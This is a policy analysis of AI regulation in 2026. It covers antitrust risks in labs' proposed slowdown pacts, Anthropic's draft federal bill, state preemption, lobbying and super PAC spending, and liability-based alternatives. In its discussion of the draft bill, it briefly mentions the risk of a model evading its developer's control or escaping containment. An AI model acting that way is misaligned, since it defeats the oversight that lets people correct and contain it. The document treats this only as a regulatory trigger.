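He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier by market share, revenue growth or the ability of their models, and that they say their lead is widening. He said they should slow down if their unreleased models frighten them, and that he would support them. But he told them to stop pretending that they need anyone's permission, or that the government must suspend antitrust law so that they can form a cartel. He also rejected the idea that they need an approval process that overrides product liability. He denied that METR, the evaluator Amodei favours, is independent of Anthropic's investors and staff, and he saw no reason for those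 evaluators to police competitors who are not at the frontier.

Sacks thought the two companies already had selfish reasons to slow down. They would face enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack, and customers dislike models that behave unpredictably. He also thought a slowdown would allow a more intelligent debate than Bernie Sanders's call to shut everything down. He considered China very unlikely to join a global agreement. In his view, if the companies refused to slow down until they got the regulatory framework they preferred, it would look like "blackmail of the public and the political system". He argued that they would earn goodwill by slowing down on their own, and that if they didn't, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture".

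Zuckerberg made the same point, saying that every lab has the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models safely, and that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he added. The example is fair, but a company that is already behind loses less by delaying a product than a company that is narrowly ahead loses by delaying research.

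The usual reply to Sacks is that a company that slows down alone lets a less careful competitor take the lead. The New Indian Express describes a model of this problem by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. Two players race for a prize that may not exist, and the outcome depends on the gap between them, the value of winning and the harm from losing control. Depending on the conditions, both pause, both race, or the leader pauses while the laggard races. In some conditions, both would rather pause, but each fears that the other will take advantage.

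The strength of the reply depends on the size of the lead. According to Erickson's column, the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. Both leaders could wait 60 to 90 days once and stay ahead of those rivals, but they would soon lose their lead if they waited that long before using every new model in their research. Each leader would also worry much more about the other, because the gap between them is small. Sacks is therefore right that the companies can manage a short pause without Congress, but his argument doesn't show that they could keep up a long one.

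His advice also conflicts with his dismissal of the two companies' worries about antitrust law. He told them that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to "agree not to build it", but an agreement between duopolists to hold back a product is the kind of agreement that antitrust law restricts.

Both companies have acted without waiting for a law. Before Sacks wrote his post, they had promised to admit embedded evaluators, and Anthropic later postponed training its next model. By Sacks's own test, that delay should count in Anthropic's favour, though Lifland estimates it gains only a few days.

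Neither side has a solution to competition from China. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Chinese state media rejected the pacing proposal as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Even if an American law stopped American companies from overtaking one another, a Chinese company could still catch up.

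### Motive and effect

Much of the case for entrenchment is about the companies' motives. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) argues that readers should first consider the interests of Anthropic, which had just gone public at about $1.5 trillion. The New Indian Express reports that President Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. More specifically, The American Conservative suggests that the labs spend huge sums on training because they fear being overtaken, and that a common slowdown would let them save money without that risk. Erickson's column puts Anthropic's losses from 2021 to 2025 at between $10 billion and $15 billion.

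Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) offers a better way to judge sincerity, by separating promises that bind the company making them from demands that also bind its competitors. Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators is a credible signal because they cost it money and reduce its secrecy. Common standards and limits on progress also restrain rivals, so asking for them is much weaker evidence of good faith. But it isn't evidence of bad faith, since someone who sincerely feared the technology would want to restrain every developer.

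The critics have interests too. Andreessen's firm makes money when the start-ups it backs succeed, and light rules for open models would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, as Khaleej Times observes. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, called the pacing plan the latest of several attempts by Silicon Valley incumbents to shape AI regulation, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Gomez competes with those incumbents, but that doesn't make him wrong, and the same is true of Amodei and Anthropic's share price.

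The motives of a rule's supporters don't determine whether it shuts out start-ups. Judging its effect requires looking at whom it covers, what it costs them and whether new developers still enter the market. Motives matter most where a law leaves room for judgement. An agency that must decide what counts as adequate safety, for example, has good reason to discount advice from a company that would profit from the decision.

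### When a slowdown becomes a cartel

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices or restricting output, are illegal *per se*, so a court will not ask whether the particular agreement did any harm. Courts judge others under the "rule of reason", weighing their benefits to competition against the harm. A bare promise by rival labs to develop more slowly could count as restricting output, and the law firm Holland & Knight warns in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a safety justification would then be unlikely to make it legal.

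Safety is hard to use as a defence even under the rule of reason, because the court weighs effects on competition. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids endangered the public, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence.

Specialists disagree about how this applies to AI. In Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, says that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and so help competition. He thinks the doctrine of ancillary restraints protects such agreements because it allows limits that support a legitimate joint project. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge says that antitrust economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output. He thinks the labs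 have weakened their own position by talking about slowing down when they could have talked about writing safety protocols together.

In *Buist v. Anthropic*, filed in California on 18 September 2026, four consumers allege that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. They want triple damages and an injunction. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, explains that the complaint relies on public statements and press reports, not leaked documents, and does not allege that the safety fears are false. Amodei had written that some conversations would need a waiver, and Altman then said that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs present the request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. They will still have to show an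 actual agreement about pace, and three executives' public praise for the same essay does not necessarily amount to one.

Amodei had asked for a "narrow waiver", and Erickson's column quotes him saying that it would help if the government mediated the discussions. Mediation alone would give the companies little legal protection. In *Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of their scheme to support petrol prices and had gone along with it, but the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. An agency's promise not to prosecute would not stop private plaintiffs such as those in *Buist* from suing, but an exemption passed by Congress would block their claims over any conduct it covered.

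An antitrust waiver that let AI companies share findings about dangerous behaviour would leave them free to race, but one that let them agree on release dates or computing budgets would remove the competition between them. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had already said that in his personal opinion "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at once, according to the Indian Express. The combination is worse than either part alone, because the exemption would stop the incumbents from competing with each other while the regulation kept others from taking their place.

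A law that ordered every frontier developer to wait would avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a statute have not made a pact. It would not remove the worry about entrenchment, because American antitrust law generally lets companies lobby together even for laws that hurt their rivals. The Supreme Court established this in 1961, in a case about railroads that campaigned against truckers.

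Some safety cooperation needs no antitrust waiver. OpenAI says it can discuss safety with Anthropic and Google without one, and several experts told The Indian Express that antitrust authorities had already approved the sharing of cybersecurity information. Holland & Knight distinguishes joint investment in safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, from an agreement to slow down together. The labs could share test methods and incident reports but keep launch dates and training plans from one another. Embedded evaluators could report any breach to a regulator instead of to rival companies. If the country wanted to limit the pace of AI development, Congress or an agency would set the limit.

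Joint standards can also weaken safety. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers the equivalent of about $1 billion because they worked together on technology to reduce emissions, then agreed not to do better than the law required. AI companies that agreed on a common safety standard might also treat it as a ceiling. Any agreement should therefore set a minimum that every company is free to exceed.

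In December 2024, the Biden administration withdrew the federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and the agencies had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral. The resulting uncertainty probably favours the largest labs, which can afford the lawyers.

### Whether regulation would replace liability

Sacks's complaint about an approval process that overrides product liability is serious. If a company could answer every lawsuit by pointing to its certificate, it would have reason to accept almost any regulatory burden to get one. Erickson adds in a column that Amodei did not mention product liability in his September essay.

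Anthropic's stated position contradicts the charge that safety rules would shield companies from liability. Its June framework said that compliance would not do so. Amodei is more explicit in his second essay, writing that regulation "should not weaken" existing tort liability, the law under which injured people sue for damages (quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). He thinks companies should pay for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, in proportion to their fault, but he disagrees with people who think liability is enough on its own.

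The position still leaves the companies some protection. "Reasonable care" is the standard for negligence, so an injured person would have to prove that the developer was careless, and a developer that had passed every required test could offer that to a jury as evidence of care. Because most American tort law is state law, a federal statute that preempted state rules on frontier AI could also eliminate some of these claims unless Congress included a clause preserving them, and the wording of that clause will matter more than Amodei's essays.

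## The case that companies capture policy by weakening rules, and their lobbying record

Other critics think the danger is the opposite of the one Sacks and Andreessen describe. They think AI companies usually win a weak law, a late one, or a federal law that cancels stronger state laws, and rarely win strict rules that hurt their rivals. Carpenter and Moss would call this weakening of rules corrosive capture.

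The people who hold this view disagree about much else. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, worry mainly about privacy, copyright, labour and discrimination. They quote Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks lobbying. It obtained documents on the EU's AI Act and concluded that technology companies had reduced their safety obligations and won exemptions for key products. The AI Now Institute, an American research group, takes a similar position. Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, worries more about catastrophes, but it also thinks the companies' influence mostly weakens laws.

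### What the studies found

Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy in January and February 2024. Most worked in universities, think tanks or advocacy groups, and two were current or former congressional staff. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

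| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews (of 17) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 | 88% |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners | 13 | 76% |
| Academic capture | Funding research and shaping its direction | 10 | 59% |
| Information management | Withholding or selecting facts about models | 9 | 53% |
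| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 | 41% |
| Media capture | Influence over press coverage | 7 | 41% |
| Donations and gifts | Campaign money, speaking invitations | 4 | 24% |

Most of the experts feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three talked about companies using AI policy against competitors, and two of those doubted that it was happening. One said developers had no market to protect because their products were not yet profitable. The other said regulatory barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first reason no longer holds, as Anthropic's stock-market value shows, but the second still partly holds at the very top of the market.

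The experts' examples of agenda-setting include telling officials that regulation would mean losing a race with China, drawing them into technical detail where the companies know more, and publishing voluntary safety policies that then become the starting point for legislation. One former congressional staffer thought large companies might want the law to copy what they already do, so that they would spend nothing more on compliance while competitors had to catch up.

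These interviews record what informed people believed in early 2024, and they can't show how often a channel changed a law. The sample was partly a convenience sample. Nobody was yet enforcing a law on general-purpose AI in the United States, Britain or the EU, so the experts were mostly predicting. Most did not think American policy reflected capture at that point, and Wei and colleagues warn against concluding that it did.

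Birhane and colleagues worked from news reports instead. They listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and looked for them in 100 articles. Twenty-five articles came from a collection the researchers had built up in a private discussion forum. The other 75 were Reuters stories published around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and the international AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. To choose them, the team narrowed 24,629 search results to Reuters stories, then to 181 relevant ones, and took a sample. Two people coded each article separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

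They counted 249 instances and found at least one in every article except 11 of the Reuters stories. The most common categories were attempts to shape public debate and evasion of existing law. Companies or officials justified their position in 49 of the articles, most often by saying regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) or amounts to red tape (15).

The total of 249 deserves limited weight. Before discussion, the two coders had marked exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles, and in 35 they had no mechanism in common. The results also depended heavily on the choice of articles, with lobbying appearing in 40 percent of the researchers' own collection but 3 percent of the Reuters sample. The broad list of capture mechanisms includes hyping a technology, complaining of unfair treatment and breaking copyright law, whereas Carpenter and Moss's test would count these as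 capture only if they moved policy away from the public interest. Birhane and colleagues say that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Coding news articles can show which tactics journalists report, but it misses private meetings that no journalist hears about.

One theory holds that companies capture agencies by overwhelming them with technical information that nobody else can match. The third study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), tested part of this theory using 40 AI dockets from ten US federal agencies. A docket is a public file that an agency opens when it plans a rule or wants advice, and anyone can send comments to it. The researchers collected 13,698 comments, discarded the very short and duplicated ones, and used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

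Businesses cited fewer sources than other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, advocacy groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many. Universities cited about eight times as much research as businesses did. Businesses were no more likely than others to cite their own work, although 38 organisations of various kinds accounted for 55 percent of self-citation.

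This counts against the burial theory, at least for public comments. It is only weak evidence against industry influence in general, because Tran and colleagues did not measure whether any comment changed a rule, and a company that can get a private meeting has less need to cite sources in a public comment. They also found that trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as individual businesses did, so some firms may leave the careful argument to their associations.

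None of the three studies traces a particular clause from a company's request to a statute. The closest evidence is a bill that a company wrote itself.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a draft federal law on frontier AI. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control.

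Under the draft bill, stopping a model would take several steps. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically assess each developer, which could pay them as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the listed kinds would have 72 hours to tell the department. Even if the department agreed, it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington for an order to shut the model down, and the draft would bar every other federal agency and officer from suspending a model, as Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains.

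The draft also overrode state and local rules on outside audits, public disclosure of risks and reporting of serious incidents. These are the main subjects of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

Nathan Calvin of Encode wrote that he was "viscerally angry" at several points while reading the draft bill. He explained, in an analysis that thezvi reprints, that the official in charge would have to show in detail that no alternative could prevent the catastrophe, and the court would owe that finding no deference. The draft required the judge to consider the harm an order would do to the developer, but listed nothing to weigh on the other side. Calvin also read one clause as an attempt to stop states from enforcing laws or court orders that suspend a model. He concluded that the bill would leave the public less protected against catastrophe than existing law does.

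Anthropic's condition for preemption was a federal law at least as strong as its June framework. Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act as a New York legislator, argued that the draft was weaker than that framework and, in places, weaker than the state laws it would replace, for example on how quickly companies must report incidents. He said that by Anthropic's standard, the draft should have contained no preemption.

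Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a legal think tank, was more favorable, calling the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than any other frontier lab had offered. He preferred its provisions for keeping evaluators on continuously and giving them access to information to those in the FRONTIER Act. But he thought it was weaker than that act in two important ways, because it gave the agency almost no power to write detailed rules and its emergency power to stop a model was narrower. He also objected that the government would not license the evaluators, who would then compete to offer the labs the cheapest and least bothersome audit.

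Bullock did see a respectable reason for limiting the emergency power: a president might use it against a company he disliked. Anthropic had grounds for that fear. The Trump administration had banned it from the Pentagon in February, and export-control restrictions forced it to take two models offline from 12 June until the end of the month, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

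Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied in a statement that appears in thezvi that the draft put the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and left out some of what the company wanted. He said the figures of 50 people and $1 billion came straight from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider them. He wrote that the standard for blocking a model should be demanding enough to prevent abuse, but not so demanding that nobody ever uses the power. He pointed out that a court could also halt a company's internal use of a model, and that companies would have to report a model that escaped containment and got into outside systems. He promised new wording on preemption that would leave states a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a lab's ability to shut a model down. He added that some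 members of Congress would not vote for a law unless it constrained regulation somewhere.

Cimino was right about where the numbers came from. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that a House discussion draft in June used nearly the same ones. But that draft uses them to define the catastrophes that a developer must plan for. Fifty casualties is a sensible cut-off for deciding which dangers belong in a safety plan. When it is the condition for stopping a model, a judge could not act under this law against a model that threatened to kill forty people.

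The word "imminent" may matter more than the numbers. Suppose an evaluator found that a new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, and that its safeguards often failed, but nobody knew of anyone trying. The expected harm would be enormous, but the developer's lawyers could make a decent case that it was not imminent. In its June framework, Anthropic had written of a "significant" risk of catastrophe. The court order, by contrast, was already an option in that framework, and it is the easiest part of the draft to defend.

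No legislature has passed the draft, so it can't be an example of completed capture. It does show that one company, when it wrote the text itself, asked for less than it had asked for in public. The company could have been protecting itself, or it could have been compromising with a Republican Congress that wanted preemption. Either motive would have led to much the same draft, so a better test will be whether Anthropic supports or resists the stronger bills that Bullock expects in the coming months.

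### Preemption as a way to weaken rules

A federal law that preempts state rules can weaken regulation even when it adds new duties. Suppose a state requires annual audits and reports within 24 hours, and Congress then passes a law requiring audits every two years and reports within 15 days. A federal ceiling would override the state's stricter rules, while a floor would leave them in place and change requirements only in states with weaker rules or none. A company that wants less regulation therefore has reason to support a modest federal law with a ceiling, and can truthfully say that it favours regulation.

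The most direct attempt, the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws that Republicans proposed in 2025, included no federal standard. The Senate struck it from a larger bill by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also withheld some broadband money from states whose laws the administration considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

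Colorado is the closest to a complete example. The state passed a broad AI law in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that mainly requires notices. According to the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, the new law dropped many important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). Policy moved towards what xAI wanted, but it is harder to say whether the lawsuits caused this, because legislators could have had their own doubts about the original law.

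The industry's argument for one national rule is mostly about cost. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, says that inconsistent state requirements weigh most on small businesses and may drive some services out of a state (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This is the fixed-cost argument again, and it is reasonable, because reading fifty statutes costs more than reading one. CCIA's estimate that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035 is much less persuasive, since it relies on the group's own assumptions about how quickly businesses would adopt AI.

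But Congress could make the rules uniform without weakening them by applying the strictest state law nationwide. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center proposed more or less this on the same panel. A company's response to that proposal would show whether it objects to the number of rules or to their strictness.

Preemption has also been a condition of getting any federal bill. According to LawAI, Representative Obernolte tried for months to find a Democrat to join him on an AI bill that overrode state laws before Representative Trahan agreed. Their FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in the same three areas as Anthropic's draft. On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both houses and had less need to concede preemption, Trahan published an outline that instead made the federal rules a minimum that states could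 exceed.

### What the companies supported and opposed

In Europe, the companies mostly pushed for weaker rules. Wei and colleagues' interviewees described attempts to narrow the AI Act by raising the compute threshold for advanced models and by defining open-source exemptions very broadly. Two interviewees independently cited Mistral, a French start-up. Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who had been a critic of the technology industry, became involved with the company and then lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. In 2023, 77 percent of the registered meetings on AI held by senior members of the European Commission were with industry.

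Mistral was a challenger, and its exemption would have helped other small developers too, so the case fits corrosive capture much better than entry-barrier capture. It also shows that small companies can weaken a safety rule, particularly when a government hopes one of them will become a national champion.

California's SB 1047 divided the industry in 2024. OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it. Anthropic asked legislators to remove much of the state's power to act before a disaster, got part of what it wanted, and then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill.

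A year later Anthropic became the first large AI company to endorse SB 53, a lighter bill about disclosure, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. An analysis for the California State Assembly describes a stronger version from the summer of 2025 that would have required annual outside audits from 2030, a requirement missing from the law that passed. In a reply to Calvin that thezvi reprints, Amodei says Anthropic argued for a stronger bill than the one California enacted and that other parties limited it.

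Anthropic also angered White House officials by lobbying members of Congress to vote against the ten-year moratorium, according to *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). This counts against the view that its policy work is only about escaping regulation, because the moratorium would have freed it from every state AI law at once. It also counts against the entrenchment theory, but less strongly, since a company that wanted barriers would also want states to remain free to create them.

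In 2026 the two largest labs disagreed again, over a bill in Massachusetts. Anthropic and Encode supported the state senate's version, while OpenAI objected and recommended something closer to the Illinois law, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Anthropic's record in Washington is less clear. Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to* relays a report by the news outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put a bipartisan Senate bill on hold. Anthropic may have wanted a weaker bill or a stronger one, but either way one company's objection was enough to delay a bill that senior senators from both parties were ready to propose.

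The companies have also offered promises in place of law. On 29 September executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, xAI, Google and Meta agreed at the White House to govern themselves through internal controls, board oversight and outside audits, and Trump called the pact "morally binding". In 2024 one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees had feared that self-regulation would replace enforceable rules in this way. So far the pact hasn't stopped Congress from working on bills, and OpenAI had called for binding rules three weeks before the pact.

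### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train frontier models, each spent a record amount on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia reported $2.15 million, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). The $7.5 million in the title comes from a watchdog, the Project On Government Oversight. The filings add up to $5.79 million, and the companies did not all use the same accounting method. Meta spent $5.9 million, more than all three together, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

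In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft stayed near their usual $6.5 million and $5 million, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. OpenAI and Anthropic together reported about $9.4 million for the first nine months of the year.

Lobbying totals don't show what a company asked for. Anthropic's filing covers children's online safety, export controls and the electricity bills of data centres, while OpenAI's covers copyright, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). The filings don't distinguish money spent arguing for SB 53 from money spent arguing against it.

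Campaign money is larger, and it is easier to interpret because the two main networks openly took opposite sides. Both worked through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, began in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its largest donors included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, along with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Public First, which wants stricter rules, received money from Anthropic and from Amodei himself.

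Public First says it spent more than $63 million on the midterms, and Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that 10 of the 17 congressional candidates Public First backed won, as did 41 of Leading the Future's 48, with two of the latter's races still undecided. Leading the Future's record is less impressive than it looks, because many of its candidates held safe seats and had little history on AI. The victories of candidates who would have won anyway don't show that the money swayed voters, though those candidates may still remember who gave it to them.

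The two networks fought hardest over Bores, who lost a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Public First, which favoured regulation, spent about $15 million for him, nearly twice the roughly $8 million that Leading the Future spent against him. Even so, people often cite the race as proof that the industry can punish a legislator who regulates it, and other legislators may well have drawn that lesson.

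After the primaries both networks grew cautious. By late October, only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to an analysis by The Intercept cited in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Meta took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put into politics. Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* notes that Brockman withdrew from a further $25 million donation in September. OpenAI came out for binding rules that same month. Leading the Future spent more on a Republican senator in South Carolina than on any other general-election candidate, but the senator lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points.

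Between the two networks, more money went to the side that wanted stricter rules, and much of it came from people with a large stake in a frontier developer. These figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action and has said that all the money is on the side of no regulation, according to Infobae. Wider political giving still makes the contest uneven. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that the two founders of Andreessen Horowitz gave $116 million in the election cycle, mostly to Republicans, and that the Brockmans gave $50 million. Those donors have many interests besides AI, so nobody can say how much of that money was meant to buy lighter rules.

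### How the record fits the two theories

If the leading developers mainly wanted barriers to entry, we would expect them to spend money lobbying for licences, low thresholds and costly duties that reach small firms. Altman asked for licences in 2023, but by 2025 he had rejected prior approval. Since then, the companies have spent money on fights over whether to have rules, how weak to make them and whether states may write their own. The exemptions that companies sought in Europe would have exempted more developers from the rules, as would Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds.

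The theory that companies capture policy by weakening rules fits more of this record than the theory that they use rules to entrench themselves. It explains the opposition to SB 1047, the campaign for preemption, xAI's lawsuit and Leading the Future. It can't easily explain why Anthropic fought the moratorium, endorsed SB 53 when other companies would not, and helped fund a campaign for stricter rules. Carpenter and Moss expected firms to unite behind lower costs, but AI companies have not done so.

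The industry is split over regulation, but not by company size. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leaders, disagreed over SB 1047, over Massachusetts and, until September, over whether federal law should bind them. Meta, one of the richest companies in the world, makes the arguments a start-up would make. Competitive position and business model seem to explain part of the split. Meta is behind and publishes its weights, whereas Anthropic sells access to a closed model and advertises its caution. Belief probably matters too, since executives who think their product could kill people have a reason to want rules regardless of profit.

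The two theories also overlap more than their supporters admit. A law that requires only what the leading developers already do, as SB 53 nearly does, is weak regulation, but it is also a small barrier to a competitor without a policy team. A federal ceiling at the same level would do more harm because it would stop states from requiring more.

A better test for capture than whether a company supports regulation is therefore whether it supports a rule that would make it change its own behaviour, and whether it still does so when the rule becomes a bill. Amodei's November essay meets the first condition, since it calls for a much longer compulsory wait than the one Anthropic is trying on its own. The October draft contained no such wait, and Cimino said the company was still working out whether ideas of that kind could become law. Until Anthropic endorses a bill that contains them, the essay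 shows only what the company says it would accept.

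## The case for regulating uses and harms instead of models

Any law that singles out a class of developers starts a dispute over who belongs in the class, and the companies with the most at stake will join in. Supporters of the fourth position want to avoid that dispute by regulating what AI systems do. Whoever causes an injury or a fraud would answer for it, whether the model came from OpenAI or a three-person start-up.

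Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), the venture capital firm with the "Little Tech" agenda, makes this case in *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*. The firm argues that if the government wants less fraud, it should prosecute people who commit fraud. In the firm's view, making everyone who builds a general-purpose tool assess how fraudsters might use it is an indirect way to reduce fraud, and start-ups are least able to handle the paperwork. The firm would have courts presume that a user, not the developer, is liable for what the user prompts a model to produce, unless the developer is clearly at fault. This would also help developers of open-weight models, who cannot control what others do with copies of their models.

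People who agree on little else support this view. Sacks said in September 2026 that developers would be liable if problems arose and that the country needed no new regulation, according to Mint's *Trump adviser Sacks says AI fears driven by fear-mongering playbook*. The same month, Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that law enforcers can already charge companies and their chief executives over dangerous or defective products, as Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* reports. AEI's *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* argues that defendants should not escape liability by blaming AI, but should not face extra legal risk merely for using it.

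Dean Ball, a policy analyst who worked on AI in the Trump administration, would add some disclosure requirements. In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, he proposes a federal law that leaves accountability to the common law, the rules judges have built up case by case. Developers that spend heavily on AI research would have to publish how they test for and reduce frontier risks, and those with many monthly users would have to publish a "model specification" describing how they intend their models to behave. Ball uses separate thresholds because the two duties suit different companies. Character.AI has a huge audience for its companion chatbots but probably a modest research budget, while Safe Superintelligence spends a great deal on research and sells nothing.

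In return, for three years states could not pass new laws aimed at AI developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. They could still regulate how therapists or schools use AI, and their general laws on consumer protection, civil rights and privacy would continue to apply. Ball considers the disclosure a small concession in exchange for preemption. Like SB 53, his bill would require little that the leading developers do not already do, so it would leave most of the regulating to the courts.

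This approach also includes rules for risky uses, such as treating patients or screening job applicants. Patients have already sued health insurers over AI systems that allegedly denied them care their doctors had recommended, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). A rule against discriminatory hiring software binds an employer no matter who built the model. But it also binds every small employer, so it can impose fixed costs on far more small organisations than a law covering five laboratories would.

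Ball (2025) warns in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that use-based regulation can easily become onerous, and that even a well-designed version is not enough for frontier AI. Making a biological weapon is already a crime, and a rule about chatbots will not deter someone willing to commit mass murder. The useful precautions, such as testing the model and making it hard to misuse, are mainly within its developer's power.

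### How a lawsuit would work

Suppose a start-up's health chatbot tells a man to take a dangerous dose of a drug, and he ends up in hospital. He could sue for negligence, the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers now, according to Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*. He would have to establish four things:

1. The developer owed him a duty of care. It generally does if its conduct creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury. The duty covers purely financial or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, so a customer whom an AI sales agent defrauds may have nobody to sue.
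2. The developer breached that duty, for example by skipping tests that a reasonably careful company would have run.
3. The breach caused the injury. It is not enough that the chatbot gave the advice. If the missing tests would not have caught the fault, he should lose.
4. He suffered damage. The court then orders the developer to pay for it, and may add punitive damages if the developer was recklessly indifferent to the danger.

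Under strict liability, an injured person could win even against a careful developer, because he would not have to prove that the developer breached a duty of care. Product liability mixes strict liability with negligence. Since 1998, the standard guidance to American judges has treated claims about a product's design more like negligence claims, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* explains.

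Courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. A federal court in Florida held in 2025 that a chatbot was one. Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026) accuses the biggest companies of taking advantage of the uncertainty and offers states a model bill to end it. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley have proposed a federal right to bring product liability claims against AI developers, according to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

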